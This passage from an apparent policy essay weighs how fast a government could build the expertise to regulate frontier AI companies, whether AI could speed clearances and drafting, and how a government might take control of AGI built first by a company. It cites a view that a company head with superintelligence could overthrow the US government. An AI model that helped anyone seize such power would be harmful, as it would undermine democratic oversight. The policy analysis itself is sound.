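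Some critics do not trust the companies to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but calls even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". These criticisms are another reason for a government to have its own specialists, without whom it could not tell whether a company was obeying the limit or whether a 60-day wait was long enough.

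### Could AI make the government faster?

The historical lead times come from governments that worked without AI. Today's models can draft legislation, compare job applications and summarise background investigations. If they halved the time needed for a Top Secret clearance, from 205 days to about 103, the last of the 200 specialists could start on about day 225 instead of day 327. AI might also do some of the specialists' work, so that a new body needed fewer of them.

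But much of the delay in creating the AEC and DHS was political. Senators disagreed about who should control the bomb and whether federal employees should keep their union rights. Although AI can write a bill in minutes, it cannot resolve disagreements like these.

Agencies may also adopt AI more slowly than the companies they supervise. Winter and Bullock expect private regulators to find it easier to use AI tools than government agencies will. The best tools would also come from the companies that the government was trying to control. The government would need to be sure that a company could not withdraw its tools during a dispute, and that the tools were reliable enough to help inspect the company's next model.

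### If a company develops AGI first

If a company develops AGI before the government is ready, the government might still take control of it. The government would still have its courts, police and army, and it could take over the company's system without having built one itself. This would be easier if the company cooperated.

How much time the government would have to take control of AGI depends on how quickly AGI gave its owner real power. Watney suggests this might take a while, because much of what experts know is not written down in a form that AI can learn from, and progress in many fields may depend on slow experiments in the physical world. But Watney does not rely on this, because there were also plausible reasons to expect AI progress to slow in each of the past three years, but it did not.

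Aschenbrenner is more worried. He thinks the head of a private company with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government. He also expects that, unless security improves, China will already have stolen the model's weights by the time AGI arrives. In that case, the US government could take over the company and still control only one copy of the AGI.
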